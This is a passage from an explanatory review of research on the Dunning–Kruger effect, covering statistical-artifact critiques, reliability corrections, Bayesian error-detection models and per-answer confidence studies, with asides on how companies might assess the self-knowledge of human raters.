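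These results all show that people who know next to nothing are fairly modest. They seem to conflict with Kruger and Dunning's finding at Cornell that the lowest scorers were the most overconfident. Much of the conflict is probably about who counts as a low scorer. *The psychology of being a beginner* notes that beginners vary, starting from "rank beginners". The bottom quarter in the Cornell grammar study had used English for years, and many of them might have placed in the middle in a survey of the general public. The measures also differ, since the grammar test had no "I don't know" option. In addition, the lower someone's score is, the more room there is to overestimate it.

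### Low scorers who claim to know little

Other researchers have found low scorers who seem well aware of their limits. Hall and Smith (2026), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain’t Much*, found little sign of the Dunning–Kruger pattern in knowledge of politics. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) describes their method. Over 11 semesters, 1,985 students on an introductory politics course took a 42-question test and rated their knowledge of American politics from 0 (none) to 10 (enough to run a presidential campaign). They got about 60% of the questions right and gave themselves modest ratings. About a third happened to take the test before rating themselves, and they rated themselves no lower than the others did, so taking the test had not made them think less of their knowledge.

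The main comparison can't show that these students judged themselves accurately. Hall and Smith divided the students into fifths by test score and again by self-rating, then subtracted one position from the other. If the fifths are equal in size, the average position is 3 on both lists and the average gap is zero, whatever the students believe. If every student had added two points to their self-rating, nobody's position would have changed. Their other method, which measures each student's distance from the average, has the same problem. The result does show that confidence relative to knowledge stayed stable from one semester to the next. But an average over all students can't show whether the weakest ones overrated themselves.

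Hall and Smith's students may have rated themselves modestly because the scale compared them with someone who could run a presidential campaign, while Cornell students compared themselves with their classmates. This is likelier than Hall and Smith's own explanation, that people overrate themselves when asked about a particular test but are humbler about a whole subject. The Cornell results don't fit that explanation well. The bottom quarter in the first logic study put their general reasoning ability at the 68th percentile and their test result at the 62nd, and the grammar students did much the same.

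Other studies of political knowledge have mostly found the usual pattern of overconfidence among low scorers. *Do Citizens Know What They Don't Know?*, by Bergeron-Boutin and Chassé, reports a survey experiment in which 700 Americans rated their knowledge either before or after a quiz. Moderately knowledgeable people gave lower ratings after the quiz, but low scorers remained fairly confident. In a study that PsyPost covered in March 2026, people were generally overconfident, and the lowest scorers were the most overconfident. Claremont McKenna College describes research on an American government course in which students who knew little at the start were disproportionately overconfident. By the end of the semester, almost half of those who showed the Dunning–Kruger pattern had become less overconfident.

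Alscher and his colleagues looked for the pattern in 1,047 German pupils who took an hour-long test of political knowledge. The sample included 613 seventh-graders, aged about 12, and 434 tenth-graders, aged about 15. The researchers expected the older pupils to judge themselves better, because the ability to monitor one's own thinking improves over those years. But they found the pattern in both grades, in much the same form. Alscher suggests that this similarity may mean the pattern is a statistical artifact. That is a reasonable suspicion, but a general improvement in self-monitoring might not help much with a subject the pupil still doesn't know. The researchers also found that pupils who considered their teachers motivating judged themselves more accurately overall but were more likely to overestimate.

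Low scorers who overestimate their scores may still know that their estimates are unreliable. Alscher describes two 2011 studies in which Miller and Geraci asked 91 and 113 psychology students to estimate their exam grades and say how confident they were in the estimates. The weaker students overestimated more but were less sure of their estimates, which suggests some awareness. In *Unskilled and unaware*, Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite. Low performers were more confident in their estimates when those estimates were worse. The question remains open, and answering it would still show only how confident people are in their estimates of their total scores.

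### Two students with the same estimate

Suppose two students each get 9 of 20 grammar questions right and estimate that they got 13, almost exactly the average for the bottom quarter at Cornell. Each therefore thinks seven answers are wrong. The first student doubts seven of her 11 wrong answers, while the second doubts seven of his nine correct ones. If a teacher rechecked only the doubted answers and corrected any mistakes, the first student's score would rise to 16 and the second's would stay at 9.

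Kruger and Dunning's method would give these two students the same result. To tell them apart, researchers need a confidence judgment on each answer, and each student needs enough right and wrong answers for researchers to compare confidence in the right ones with confidence in the wrong ones.

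## Is the Dunning–Kruger pattern a statistical artifact?

Critics of the Cornell studies accept that low scorers overestimate themselves more than anyone else does, but they dispute the reason. According to the noise-plus-bias account, everyone estimates their own performance imprecisely and, on many tasks, too favourably. Together, these errors are enough to produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern, even if weak and strong performers have equally good insight.

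### The pattern without any difference in insight

Suppose everyone in a group places themselves at the 60th percentile. Nobody has any insight into their rank, so the weakest have no less than the strongest. But if we divide the group into quarters by actual score, the bottom quarter (whose true percentiles average 12.5) overestimates by 47.5 points on average, and the top quarter (whose true percentiles average 87.5) underestimates by 27.5.

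Most people know at least a little about how they have done. So suppose instead that estimates rise with true rank, only slowly:

estimate = 60 + 0.4 × (true percentile − 50)

Someone who is 10 points higher in the real ranking now places themselves 4 points higher on average, and this difference is the same at the bottom and the top.

| Quarter | True percentile | Error if everyone says 60 | Estimate from the formula | Error with the formula |
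|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | +47.5 | 45 | +32.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | +22.5 | 55 | +17.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | −2.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | −27.5 | 75 | −12.5 |

The shallow slope makes the errors positive at the bottom and negative at the top. The bottom quarter is further off than the top only because the average estimate is 60 when the average rank has to be 50, which adds 10 points to every error. With an average estimate of 50, the errors would be +22.5 and −22.5. If the task felt so hard that the average estimate was 40, they would be +12.5 and −32.5, and the top quarter would appear to judge themselves least accurately.

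The real data are close to the first, flat case. In the Cornell grammar study, the bottom and top quarters' estimates of their own ability differed by only five percentile points, although their actual ranks differed by almost 80.

### Luck, imprecision and optimism

Three things can contribute to the pattern, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

A test score is partly luck. The bottom quarter of scorers includes some people who guessed badly or misread a question and would do better on another test. Their score makes them look weaker than they are, so even an accurate estimate of their own ability looks inflated. Researchers can deal with this by grouping people by their score on one half of the test and comparing their estimates with their score on the other half, since bad luck in one half doesn't carry over. They can also measure how closely two tests agree and correct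 for the disagreement (a reliability correction).

The weak correlation between estimates and scores is a separate matter, and it would remain if the test were perfect. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, compare it to height and weight. Both can be measured precisely, yet the shortest people are, on average, less extreme in weight than in height, because the two are imperfectly correlated. If scores and estimates are both expressed in standard deviations from their averages, and r is the correlation between them, the rule is:

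average estimate = r × score

Whenever the correlation (r) between people's estimates and their scores is below 1, low scorers' estimates are nearer the average than their scores are. Split halves and reliability corrections can't remove this pattern, because the imprecision is in people's estimates rather than in the test. But researchers can look for patterns that wouldn't appear if everyone's estimates were equally imprecise. If low scorers have worse insight, their estimates might scatter more widely around the regression line (unequal error variance), or the line might be flatter among low scorers than among high scorers (curvature).

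People also tend to rate themselves above average. This raises everyone's estimates, so a researcher can subtract the average overestimate and see what is left. A uniform increase doesn't affect tests for curvature or unequal error variance, because it neither bends the line nor widens the scatter at one end.

### The first critics and the replies to them

Krueger and Mueller's *Unskilled, unaware, or both* (2002) was the first paper to make this case against the Cornell studies. (Krueger is not the Kruger who ran them.) They repeated the basic experiment and looked for other variables that might connect low skill with poor self-estimates, but found none. When they statistically removed either the regression or the better-than-average tendency, low scorers' errors were no longer larger than high scorers'. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to make the mistake of ignoring their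 own estimates of how others had done when working out where they ranked.

Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal that an unreliable test might contribute to the pattern but couldn't fully explain it. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, an essay on the Replicability-Index website, argues that this answers only half the criticism. According to the essay, the main argument was about the weak correlation between students' estimates and their scores, and the unreliable test was a side issue, since a student who got 60% of the questions right really did get 60%. This seems right, although luck still matters a little because students can't tell which of their blind guesses were right, which is one reason the correlation is weak.

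The essay also describes a 2002 simulation by Ackerman, Beier and Bowen of 500 people, with a correlation of 0.19 between knowledge and self-reported knowledge, matching a figure from Cornell. The bottom quarter averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge but only 0.21 below it in self-reports. This is close to the 0.23 expected from the rule above (0.19 × 1.22), even though the simulation included no real people who could lack insight.

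Dunning later replied that calling the pattern regression to the mean only relabels it, and that someone still has to explain why people's estimates track their performance so poorly. This is reasonable, because the noise-plus-bias model describes how the errors are arranged without explaining where the noise comes from. But the stronger version of the dual-burden account is true only if low scorers are worse at using what they know, which is a more specific claim than that their estimates are noisy.

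Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) challenged the pattern in another way, by changing how hard the task felt. As Ehrlinger and colleagues describe the experiments, people did an easy or difficult version of a trivia quiz or word game and then ranked themselves against their peers. After an easy version, everyone thought they had done well, so the weak performers looked grossly overconfident. After a difficult one, everyone thought they had done badly, so the weak performers looked accurate and the strong ones far too modest, as in the case above where the average estimate is 40.

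Ehrlinger and colleagues objected that these were unfamiliar tasks, picked to feel easy or hard, and that the Cornell tests had not been easy. They also thought ranks only partly showed how people judge their own performance. On a hard task, people may know that they struggled without realising that everyone else did too, which would make them rank themselves too low whatever they thought of their own score. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their own performance but mistakenly believe they are worse than others. A company could therefore find its raters overconfident if it asks "How many of your scores are right?" and underconfident if it asks "Are you better than the other raters?"

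### What a reliability correction can show

To answer both criticisms, Ehrlinger and colleagues studied 124 psychology students taking a real, challenging course exam, on which the average score was 71%. The bottom quarter scored 22.2 out of 40 but thought they had scored 30.4. They placed their performance at the 61st percentile when it was at the 15th.

Students' scores on this exam correlated at only 0.50 with their scores on the next one, so there was plenty of luck to correct for. The correction divides the slope of the line relating estimates to scores by the reliability:

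corrected slope = observed slope / reliability

Here it doubles the slope, from about 0.2 to about 0.4. The bottom quarter's overestimate fell only from 8.4 points to 7.2, while the top quarter's underestimate almost vanished, going from 1.7 points to 0.2. (The 8.4 comes from the fitted line, which is why it differs slightly from the gap between 30.4 and 22.2.)

Ehrlinger and colleagues took this as evidence against the regression explanation. It is good evidence that luck in the exam wasn't the main cause, but the noise-plus-bias account also predicts the corrected figures. On average, students estimated 32.0 and scored 28.5, so they were 3.5 points too optimistic. A line with a slope of 0.4 through those averages gives an estimate of 32.0 − 0.4 × 6.3 = 29.5 at a score of 22.2, which is 6.3 below average. That estimate is 7.3 too high. At the top quarter's score of 34.8, the line gives 34.5,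 or 0.3 too low. These results match the corrected figures because the researchers read those figures off a straight line. A straight line has the same slope for weak and strong students, so this method couldn't have shown that the weak ones had less insight.

The same limit applies to their other study, of 58 debaters at a Cornell tournament who weren't told their results until after six rounds. The bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. Judges' scores were much more consistent than exam marks, with a reliability of 0.85, so correcting for luck reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate of those scores only from 2.0 points to 1.9.

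### How accurate is "fairly accurate"?

Edward Nuhfer and his colleagues published simulations with random numbers in 2016 and data from real people in 2017. Eric Gaze, who worked on both papers, gives the simplest version of the argument in his Scientific American essay. If a computer assigns test scores and self-rankings at random, the self-rankings in each quarter of scorers average 50, so the bottom quarter overestimates by 37.5 points "without any humans involved".

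A quartile graph made from random numbers can look impressive even though the numbers reflect no self-insight. This doesn't mean that people's self-estimates are random. In *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues concluded from the 2017 data that self-assessments generally reflect real competence. They also found that experts assess themselves more accurately than novices do, which gives some support to the idea that knowing more helps people judge themselves.

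In one of the group's studies, students rated themselves on each of 25 science questions as "nailed it", "not sure" or "no idea". Nearly 80% of the unskilled students were fairly good at estimating their ability, according to the Social Science Space version of Gaze's essay.

Part of this dispute is about how large an error can be before a self-assessment stops being "fairly good". Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, complains that the 2017 paper collected detailed self-assessments and then sorted people into crude groups, such as those more or less than 20 points overconfident. The complaint has some force. In the Cornell grammar study, the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by an average of 3.7 questions out of 20, or 18.5 percentage points. A researcher using a 20-point cut-off could call that average student reasonably accurate, but Kruger and Dunning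 presented the same result as a serious failure of self-knowledge. An error that size would matter to a company trying to find out whether a rater is right 60% or 75% of the time, because it is larger than the difference between the two.

### Looking for a bend in the line

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tried to avoid quartile graphs. They gave 929 people an intelligence test, had them rate their own intelligence on a 25-point scale, and tested for curvature and unequal error variance. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (Hiller, 2023) describes both tests and their results.

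The Glejser test checks for unequal error variance. It fits a line that predicts people's self-ratings from their scores, then correlates each person's distance from the line, whether above or below, with their score. If low scorers judged themselves more erratically than high scorers, the correlation would be clearly negative. It was −0.05, close to zero. The relation between intelligence and self-rating was also linear.

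Hiller accepts the logic of these tests but thinks the researchers distorted the data before running them. They converted the 25-point scale into IQ points in equal steps, so that 1 became 40, 13 became 100 and 25 became 160. Someone who marked 20 therefore counted as claiming an IQ of 135, higher than 99% of people. Hiller thinks this person more likely meant "better than about 80% of people", an IQ of roughly 112. Similarly, a mark of 10 counted as 85 when the person may have meant about 96. The conversion would shrink the overestimates of low scorers and inflate those of high scorers, which could hide a real difference between the two groups.

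The reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, reports that a reanalysis of the data with Hiller's conversion still found no evidence for the Dunning–Kruger hypothesis. This answers the objection for this data set. Hiller's broader concern remains, because nobody knows whether the steps on such a scale feel equal to the people using it, and unequal steps can make a linear relationship look nonlinear or a nonlinear one look linear. The concern also applies to the 2023 replication by Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden, who measured self-rated intelligence with one question that had six possible answers and another that had four. Hiller also notes that Gignac himself has since questioned whether the Glejser test is valid for this purpose.

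Asking people how many questions they got right avoids the problem, since estimates and scores are then in the same units. However, detecting a slight bend in the line relating estimates to scores takes a lot of people.

### A model with a separate chance of misjudging each answer

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) collected that many in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. To separate two psychological explanations, they first wrote both as versions of one mathematical model.

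In the model, people start with a belief about their ability in the subject. During the test they form an impression of whether each answer is right, and afterwards they use those impressions to update their starting belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If everyone starts out expecting to do fairly well, low scorers will overestimate themselves and top scorers will underestimate themselves. This resembles regression to the mean, but it comes from how people reason, not from how the researcher graphs the data.

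How far people move from their starting belief depends on ε (epsilon), the chance that they misjudge whether one of their own answers was right. If someone gets a share p of the questions right, the share they think they got right is:

believed success = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The first term counts right answers that the person recognises as right, and the second counts wrong answers that they mistake for right ones. Suppose two people get 60% and 90% of the questions right. With ε at 0.1, they believe they got 58% and 82%. With ε at 0.4, they believe they got 52% and 58%, so the 30-point gap between their actual scores becomes a 6-point gap between their believed scores. At 0.5, their judgments of each answer are no better than a coin toss, and everyone's believed success is 50%. Impressions this poor are weak evidence, so people rely on what they believed before the test.

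In this formula, poor error detection pulls a person's estimate of their total towards 50% from both sides. With ε at 0.4, someone who gets 30% right believes they got 46%, but someone who gets 60% right believes they got 52%. A rater marking answers "correct" or "incorrect" will seldom be right less than half the time. If such a rater overrates their accuracy, there must be another cause, perhaps an inflated starting belief or a tendency to mistake wrong verdicts for right ones more often than the reverse, which a single ε doesn't allow.

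Jansen and colleagues compared a version of the model in which ε is the same for everyone with one in which ε falls steadily as scores rise. The second version is their mathematical form of the dual-burden account. It predicts that estimates will hardly change with the score among low scorers and will rise faster among high scorers.

They then repeated two of the Cornell studies online, using the closest available versions of the original grammar and logic questions. They aimed for 4,000 people per study and analysed 3,515 for grammar and 3,543 for logic, after excluding those who failed an instruction check, rushed or appeared to have taken part twice. On average, people got 10.2 of 20 grammar questions right and estimated 12.5. For logic, the figures were 9.4 and 10.9.

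In both studies, the version with a larger ε for low scorers fitted better.

| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit with the same ε for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best fit with ε falling as scores rise: at a score of 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| The same fit at a perfect score | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Improvement in BIC | 29 | 49 |
| Reduction in squared error | 1.0% | 1.6% |

BIC measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Statisticians usually treat an improvement of ten as very strong evidence, so the bend is unlikely to be due to chance. A curved line also fitted both data sets better than a straight one. Adding the excluded people back made no real difference.

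But the bend is small, as the last row of the table shows. McIntosh and Della Sala object that it accounts for only a small fraction of the classic pattern, at the extreme ends of the range. When Jansen and colleagues grouped their own data into quarters, the two versions of the model looked the same because their predictions are so close. For someone who gets 5 of 20 grammar questions right, letting ε vary raises it from 0.40 to 0.425, which raises believed success from 45% to 46%. Both versions also leave more than 90% of the variation in people's estimates unexplained.

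The cause of the bend is also uncertain. Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from people's estimates of their total scores and never asked them whether particular answers were right. They acknowledge that a different parameter, how firmly people hold their starting belief, can produce nearly the same predictions. Estimates of a total therefore can't show whether low scorers are worse at spotting their errors, or notice as many as anyone else but are slower to change their minds about how good they are.

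Still, the study makes Gignac and Zajenkowski's result less decisive. Before collecting data, Jansen and colleagues simulated samples of 4,000 in which the dual-burden version held as strongly as their pilot data suggested. The simulated samples favoured that version 85% of the time for grammar and 82% for logic. If the difference in self-rated intelligence is that small, a study of 929 people could easily have missed it.

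### Medical students who failed and didn't know it

McIntosh and Della Sala brought the argument to a wider audience with *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. They accused researchers of "double dipping", or using the same score to decide both who is unskilled and who has overestimated.

Dunning replied that the pattern survives when researchers sort people by a separate measure of skill. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) asked economics students to estimate their exam results, but sorted them by their grades in earlier courses. The pattern was smaller but still clear. McIntosh and Della Sala agreed, and said this proved their point, because regression occurs between any two measures that are imperfectly correlated. Using separate grades corrects for luck on the day of the exam, but not for the imprecision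 of the students' estimates.

Dunning's more interesting evidence doesn't use percentiles. In a 2006 study by Vnuk, Owen and Plummer, 95 medical students took a practical test in resuscitation. Thirty-six failed, but only three of them realised it. After watching a video of their performance, 17 of the 36 did.

These numbers show that people can fail at something important without noticing, but they don't show that the weak students had less insight than the strong ones. Suppose every student, regardless of result, had an 8% chance of believing that they had failed. About three of the 36 who failed would then recognize it, matching the actual count, and about five of the 59 who passed would wrongly think they had failed. Dunning doesn't give the real number for those 59. If it was close to zero, the students who failed had some inkling of it. If it was about five, neither group had any insight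 into whether they had passed.

The change after the video is better evidence of whether people can find their mistakes. Fourteen more students recognised that they had failed after watching themselves, so they must have known enough to see what was wrong, and had probably been too busy to notice at the time. The other 19 watched the video and still didn't recognise that they had failed. They may not have known what correct resuscitation looks like, as the dual-burden account would predict, or they may have noticed their mistakes but thought them too minor to fail for.

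McIntosh and Della Sala criticized some of Dunning's other examples more harshly. In a survey of 1,300 Americans, the people who claimed to know as much as doctors about the causes of autism, and who endorsed many myths about it, knew the least. If the knowledge test included some of those myths, the researchers measured the same thing twice.

### People who were only guessing

The analysis so far depends on people having made an effort. Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026) argue in *Unskilled but Aware of It* that the largest overestimates come from people who didn't. They analysed 11,229 pairs of scores, each consisting of a person's result on a low-stakes science literacy test and their rating of their own performance afterwards. They also simulated 11,229 people who answered and rated themselves at random.

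They concluded that at least 90% of the real participants had engaged sincerely and judged themselves reasonably well, making modest errors and underestimating themselves as often as they overestimated. Random guessers could account for nearly all the gross overestimates.

Participants who answer at random can inflate the average overestimate among low scorers. If participants guess on every question of a four-option test and then pick a random self-rating from 0 to 100%, they will score about 25% and rate themselves at 50% on average. More than half of them will appear to overestimate themselves by over 20 points. If 50 people in a sample of 1,000 do this, nearly all of them will be among the lowest 250, where they make up about a fifth of the group. If these guessers overestimate by 25 points on average and the other low scorers by 5, the bottom quarter's average overestimate is 9 points,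 almost double the average for those who were trying.

Guessers could account for the gross overestimates, but a simulation can't show that they did, because it can't identify which real people were guessing. Guessing also doesn't explain the pattern everywhere. Students sitting a course exam have good reason to try, yet the bottom quarter in Ehrlinger and colleagues' study still overestimated by about eight points out of 40. Jansen and colleagues removed about 6% of their participants for failing the instruction check or finishing in under five minutes, to keep inattentive people out of the low-scoring group, and the pattern remained.

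Guessing also distorts better measures of insight, including those, like the AUC, that compare confidence in right and wrong answers. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021) examined this problem for multiple-choice tests, where it affects low performers more. Suppose two raters each mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect, saying "sure" when they know the verdict and "unsure" when they are guessing. The first knows 40 verdicts and guesses the other 60, getting 30 of those right by luck. The second knows 80 and guesses 20, getting 10 right. The AUC is 0.79 for the first rater and 0.94 for the second. Both have perfect insight into what they know, but the first scores lower because more of their right verdicts are lucky guesses, which they rightly marked "unsure".

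Paid raters have reasons to guess that don't apply to students. They may be working against a clock on a subject they never chose, and at least one OpenAI contractor has admitted to sometimes choosing at random. Suppose a company has 100 raters. Ninety of them try and are right 75% of the time, while ten click at random and are right 50% of the time. If all of them tell the company that they are about 80% accurate, the bottom tenth will look too unskilled to know how badly they did, even though they know they were guessing and have a motive not to say so. Teaching them the subject would waste money. The company would learn more by planting some very easy items among the hard ones, since someone who tries but only half knows the subject should still get those right.

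### What survives on each side

A graph of estimated and real scores for each quarter of participants would look much the same whether or not low scorers had worse insight into their own performance, so the critics are right that it can't be evidence that they do. This criticism applies to Kruger and Dunning's comparisons of quarters, though not to their randomised training experiment, and to the many later studies that copied those comparisons. Correcting for unreliable tests doesn't solve the problem.

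Dunning is right that the errors are real whatever produces them. He cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology placement, in which those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average. Someone deciding whether those students should treat patients would want to know about that overestimate, whether or not regression to the mean contributed to it. A company that lets raters decide for themselves whether they are good enough to score medical answers would want to know about similar overestimates among its raters.

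Both sides also accept that following a wrong rule can make people overconfident. Dunning's example asks what £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. The answer is £265, but some people add £5 a year and are quite confident in their answer of £200, while people without a firm theory are more aware that they don't know.

Researchers still dispute whether low scorers in general are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. McIntosh and Della Sala expect that proper measurement will often show that they are, but don't think this would make low scorers overconfident or deluded. Measuring this ability means asking people how sure they are of each answer, as McIntosh and colleagues later did.

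## Experiments that ask for confidence in each answer

McIntosh and colleagues gave people a long series of puzzles and asked how sure they were of each answer. The study was a Registered Report, which means the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. This leaves researchers less room to try several analyses and publish the most convenient one, which matters in a dispute that had already lasted 20 years.

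### Ninety puzzles, ninety confidence ratings

The 151 participants were students and graduates, mostly from the University of Edinburgh. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and participants chose which of two pieces completed it. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds. Participants did 48 puzzles without rating their confidence, then 90 in which they rated their confidence in each answer from 1 (very uncertain) to 4 (very certain). Afterwards they estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh students. They also estimated their score on the 90 puzzles, from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

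The researchers used the 48 puzzles to measure skill and the 90 for everything else, so that luck in one set wouldn't create the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The pattern still appeared. Skill correlated at −0.57 with how far people overestimated their rank, and at −0.43 with how far they overestimated their score. On average, though, people underestimated their score, guessing 62 when they had scored 78. The researchers suspect that participants hadn't allowed for practice, because the average on the 48 earlier puzzles was only 56.

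The confidence ratings gave three measures of how people judged single answers. The table shows how each correlated with people's ability to tell right pieces from wrong ones (d′) in the same 90 puzzles.

| | Rank correlation with d′ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d′) | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′ / d′) | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
| Metacognitive bias | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

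Weak performers' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones less well than strong performers' confidence did. But weak performers used the evidence they had about as well as strong performers, and they were less confident overall. The stronger version of the dual-burden account requires efficiency in using evidence to rise with skill, and it didn't.

Efficiency has d′ as its denominator, so random error in d′ pushes the correlation below zero and could hide a small real improvement with skill. Correlating efficiency with skill on the 48 separate puzzles avoids most of this problem, and the result was almost the same (−0.12). The researchers also removed six people with extremely high efficiency. All six had a low d′, which makes the ratio unstable.

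It is harder to say whether the weakest performers were unsure enough. They did barely better than chance, yet their confidence averaged about 2.3, near the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues point out that the best performers also averaged about 2.3 on the puzzles they got wrong, so people seem to choose ratings around that level when a puzzle is too hard for them. They add that people may avoid 1 because it sounds like certainty that the answer is wrong.

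When a weak performer and a strong performer both rate their confidence as "3", the weak performer may be wrong more often, because evidence that feels equally strong is less reliable when a person's evidence is generally poorer. Researchers can't tell from a scale without percentages whether either group is overconfident.

### Whether poor insight inflates people's estimates

Weak performers might have overrated their totals because they couldn't tell which answers were wrong, or because their scores were low and everyone's estimates were vague. McIntosh and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a path analysis, which divides a correlation into routes through other variables. Their model linked skill on the 48 puzzles to overestimation on the 90 by one route through people's actual scores and others through sensitivity, efficiency and bias. A route's strength is the effect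 of skill on the variable in the middle, multiplied by that variable's effect on overestimation when the others are held constant. A negative route strengthens the Dunning–Kruger pattern, and a positive one weakens it.

For estimates of rank, the total was −0.54, with −0.69 from the route through actual scores and +0.15 from the metacognitive routes combined. If poor insight made weak performers overrate themselves, the metacognitive routes should have been negative. This is the main reason McIntosh and colleagues say their data refute the dual-burden account.

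The large route through scores is mostly arithmetic, as they acknowledge, because overestimation is the estimate minus the score.

The result for estimated scores is less clear. In the full model, the metacognitive routes added up to −0.12, in the direction the dual-burden account predicts, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.08. The total became positive (+0.15) only after the researchers dropped the routes through efficiency and bias, following a procedure they had planned in advance.

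They also found that a model with no metacognitive routes had a much better (lower) AIC, a measure of fit that penalises complexity. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because each variable they removed lowered AIC by roughly 1,300 to 1,450, probably because a model with fewer variables has less data to predict.

The finding on efficiency doesn't depend on the path analysis, and it is the stronger evidence against the idea that unskilled people are bad at introspection. But it doesn't rule out a difference as small as the one Jansen and colleagues needed thousands of people to detect.

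### Good introspection, poor warnings

A company that uses someone's scores needs that person to be less confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones, and has little reason to care how efficiently they introspect. Whether their confidence differs in this way depends on their sensitivity, which was lower among weak performers.

The signal detection model shows how much this can matter. Suppose two raters have perfect introspection (an efficiency of 1), but one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2. An expert rechecks the 20 verdicts in every 100 that each rater is least sure of.

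| Per 100 verdicts | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31 | 16 |
| Wrong verdicts among the 20 rechecked | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong verdicts among the other 80 | 22 | 8 |

The expert finds about the same number of errors for both raters, but misses nearly three times as many of the weaker rater's. Teaching the weaker rater to reflect on their confidence wouldn't help much, since they already use all the evidence they have. They need more knowledge of the subject or new information about the answer.

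### Students who were sure of right and wrong answers alike

Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), however, found that low performers were highly confident in both their correct and their incorrect answers. The researchers had 383 undergraduates take a 20-question English test, judge whether each answer was right, and estimate their total score. They take the result as support for the dual-burden account, but have published the study only as a conference abstract, without effect sizes.

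If the result holds up, it conflicts with the low confidence of weak performers in Edinburgh, but not necessarily with their normal efficiency, because high confidence in everything could come from mistaking poor evidence for good. The tasks may also explain the difference. People who don't see the logic of a shape puzzle usually know they are stuck, whereas a student with a wrong idea about English grammar has an answer ready.

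In 2024, Coutinho and colleagues asked 653 students in the United Arab Emirates how sure they were of their estimated total on a course quiz, rather than of each answer. The bottom quarter scored 47 out of 100 on average and estimated 71. They rated their confidence in that estimate at 3.2 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in the top quarter. For each additional ten points of error in the estimate, confidence was 0.19 points higher in the bottom quarter and 0.52 points lower in the top quarter.

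Coutinho and colleagues conclude that low performers don't realise their estimates are biased. But both results could occur without any difference in insight between low and high performers, because in every quarter, students who estimated a higher score were also surer of the estimate. Nearly everyone in the bottom quarter overestimated, so a higher estimate usually meant a bigger error. The top quarter slightly underestimated on average, so a higher estimate was often closer to the truth.

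Other results they review lie between these extremes. Händel and Fritzsche (2016) asked students to estimate their performance on single questions and their total scores, then to rate their confidence in those estimates. Low performers were less confident than high performers. But Fritzsche and others reanalysed the data in 2018 and found that low performers' confidence didn't vary significantly with the accuracy of their estimates. These students seem to have known that their estimates were generally unreliable, but not which ones were wrong.

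### Wrong answers that come quickly

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? The answer is second, but "first" comes to mind at once.

In *Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2021), Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues gave seven such questions to 169 women at Zayed University in Abu Dhabi, then asked them how many they had got right. The table compares each group's estimate with the sum of its right answers and its tempting wrong ones.

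| Quarter | Right | Tempting wrong answers | Sum | Estimated number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0.56 | 4.21 | 4.77 | 4.81 |
| Second | 2.00 | 2.82 | 4.82 | 4.94 |
| Third | 3.00 | 2.35 | 5.35 | 4.68 |
| Top | 4.25 | 1.67 | 5.92 | 5.25 |

In the lower two groups, the average estimate almost exactly equals the average number of correct answers plus tempting wrong ones. People would give that estimate if they took every tempting answer to be right and noticed all their other mistakes. The match may be partly a coincidence, because all four groups estimated about five. Among individuals in the bottom quarter, that sum explained only 6% of the variation in estimates.

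The researchers also found that tempting errors predicted overestimation better than other errors did. In the bottom quarter, each tempting error was associated with 0.91 points of extra overestimation, and each other error with 0.66. Most of both figures again comes from arithmetic, since any error lowers the score that the researchers subtract from the estimate. The difference of 0.25 is the only evidence here that people were more likely to count tempting errors as right, and it is small compared with the uncertainty in the two figures.

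Pennycook and colleagues (2017), in *Dunning-Kruger effects in reasoning*, had also found large overestimates among the lowest scorers on a similar test, who got 1.4 of eight questions right and estimated 4.8. Neither study asked people how confident they were in each answer, so neither can show which answers they trusted.

An experiment by Thompson and others, which Coutinho and colleagues describe, comes closer. People gave the first answer that came to mind and immediately rated how right it felt. The faster an answer came, the more right it felt. Speed is usually a good clue that an answer is right, but in this experiment the intuitive answers were all wrong.

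People can also reach a wrong answer slowly and still feel sure of it, as when they consistently apply a wrong rule, which Williams, Dunning and Kruger studied in 2013. Their work concerns overall self-ratings, but people would presumably also feel sure of each answer the rule produced.

Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) point out that people who reject an obvious but wrong answer know that others may have fallen for it, which helps them judge how they compare. People who give the obvious answer are likely to think that it is right and that everyone else gave it too, and they may well be correct about everyone else. A rater who shares an AI system's mistake could therefore look at colleagues' scores, find that they agree, and become surer of a false positive.

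### Confidence follows the popular answer

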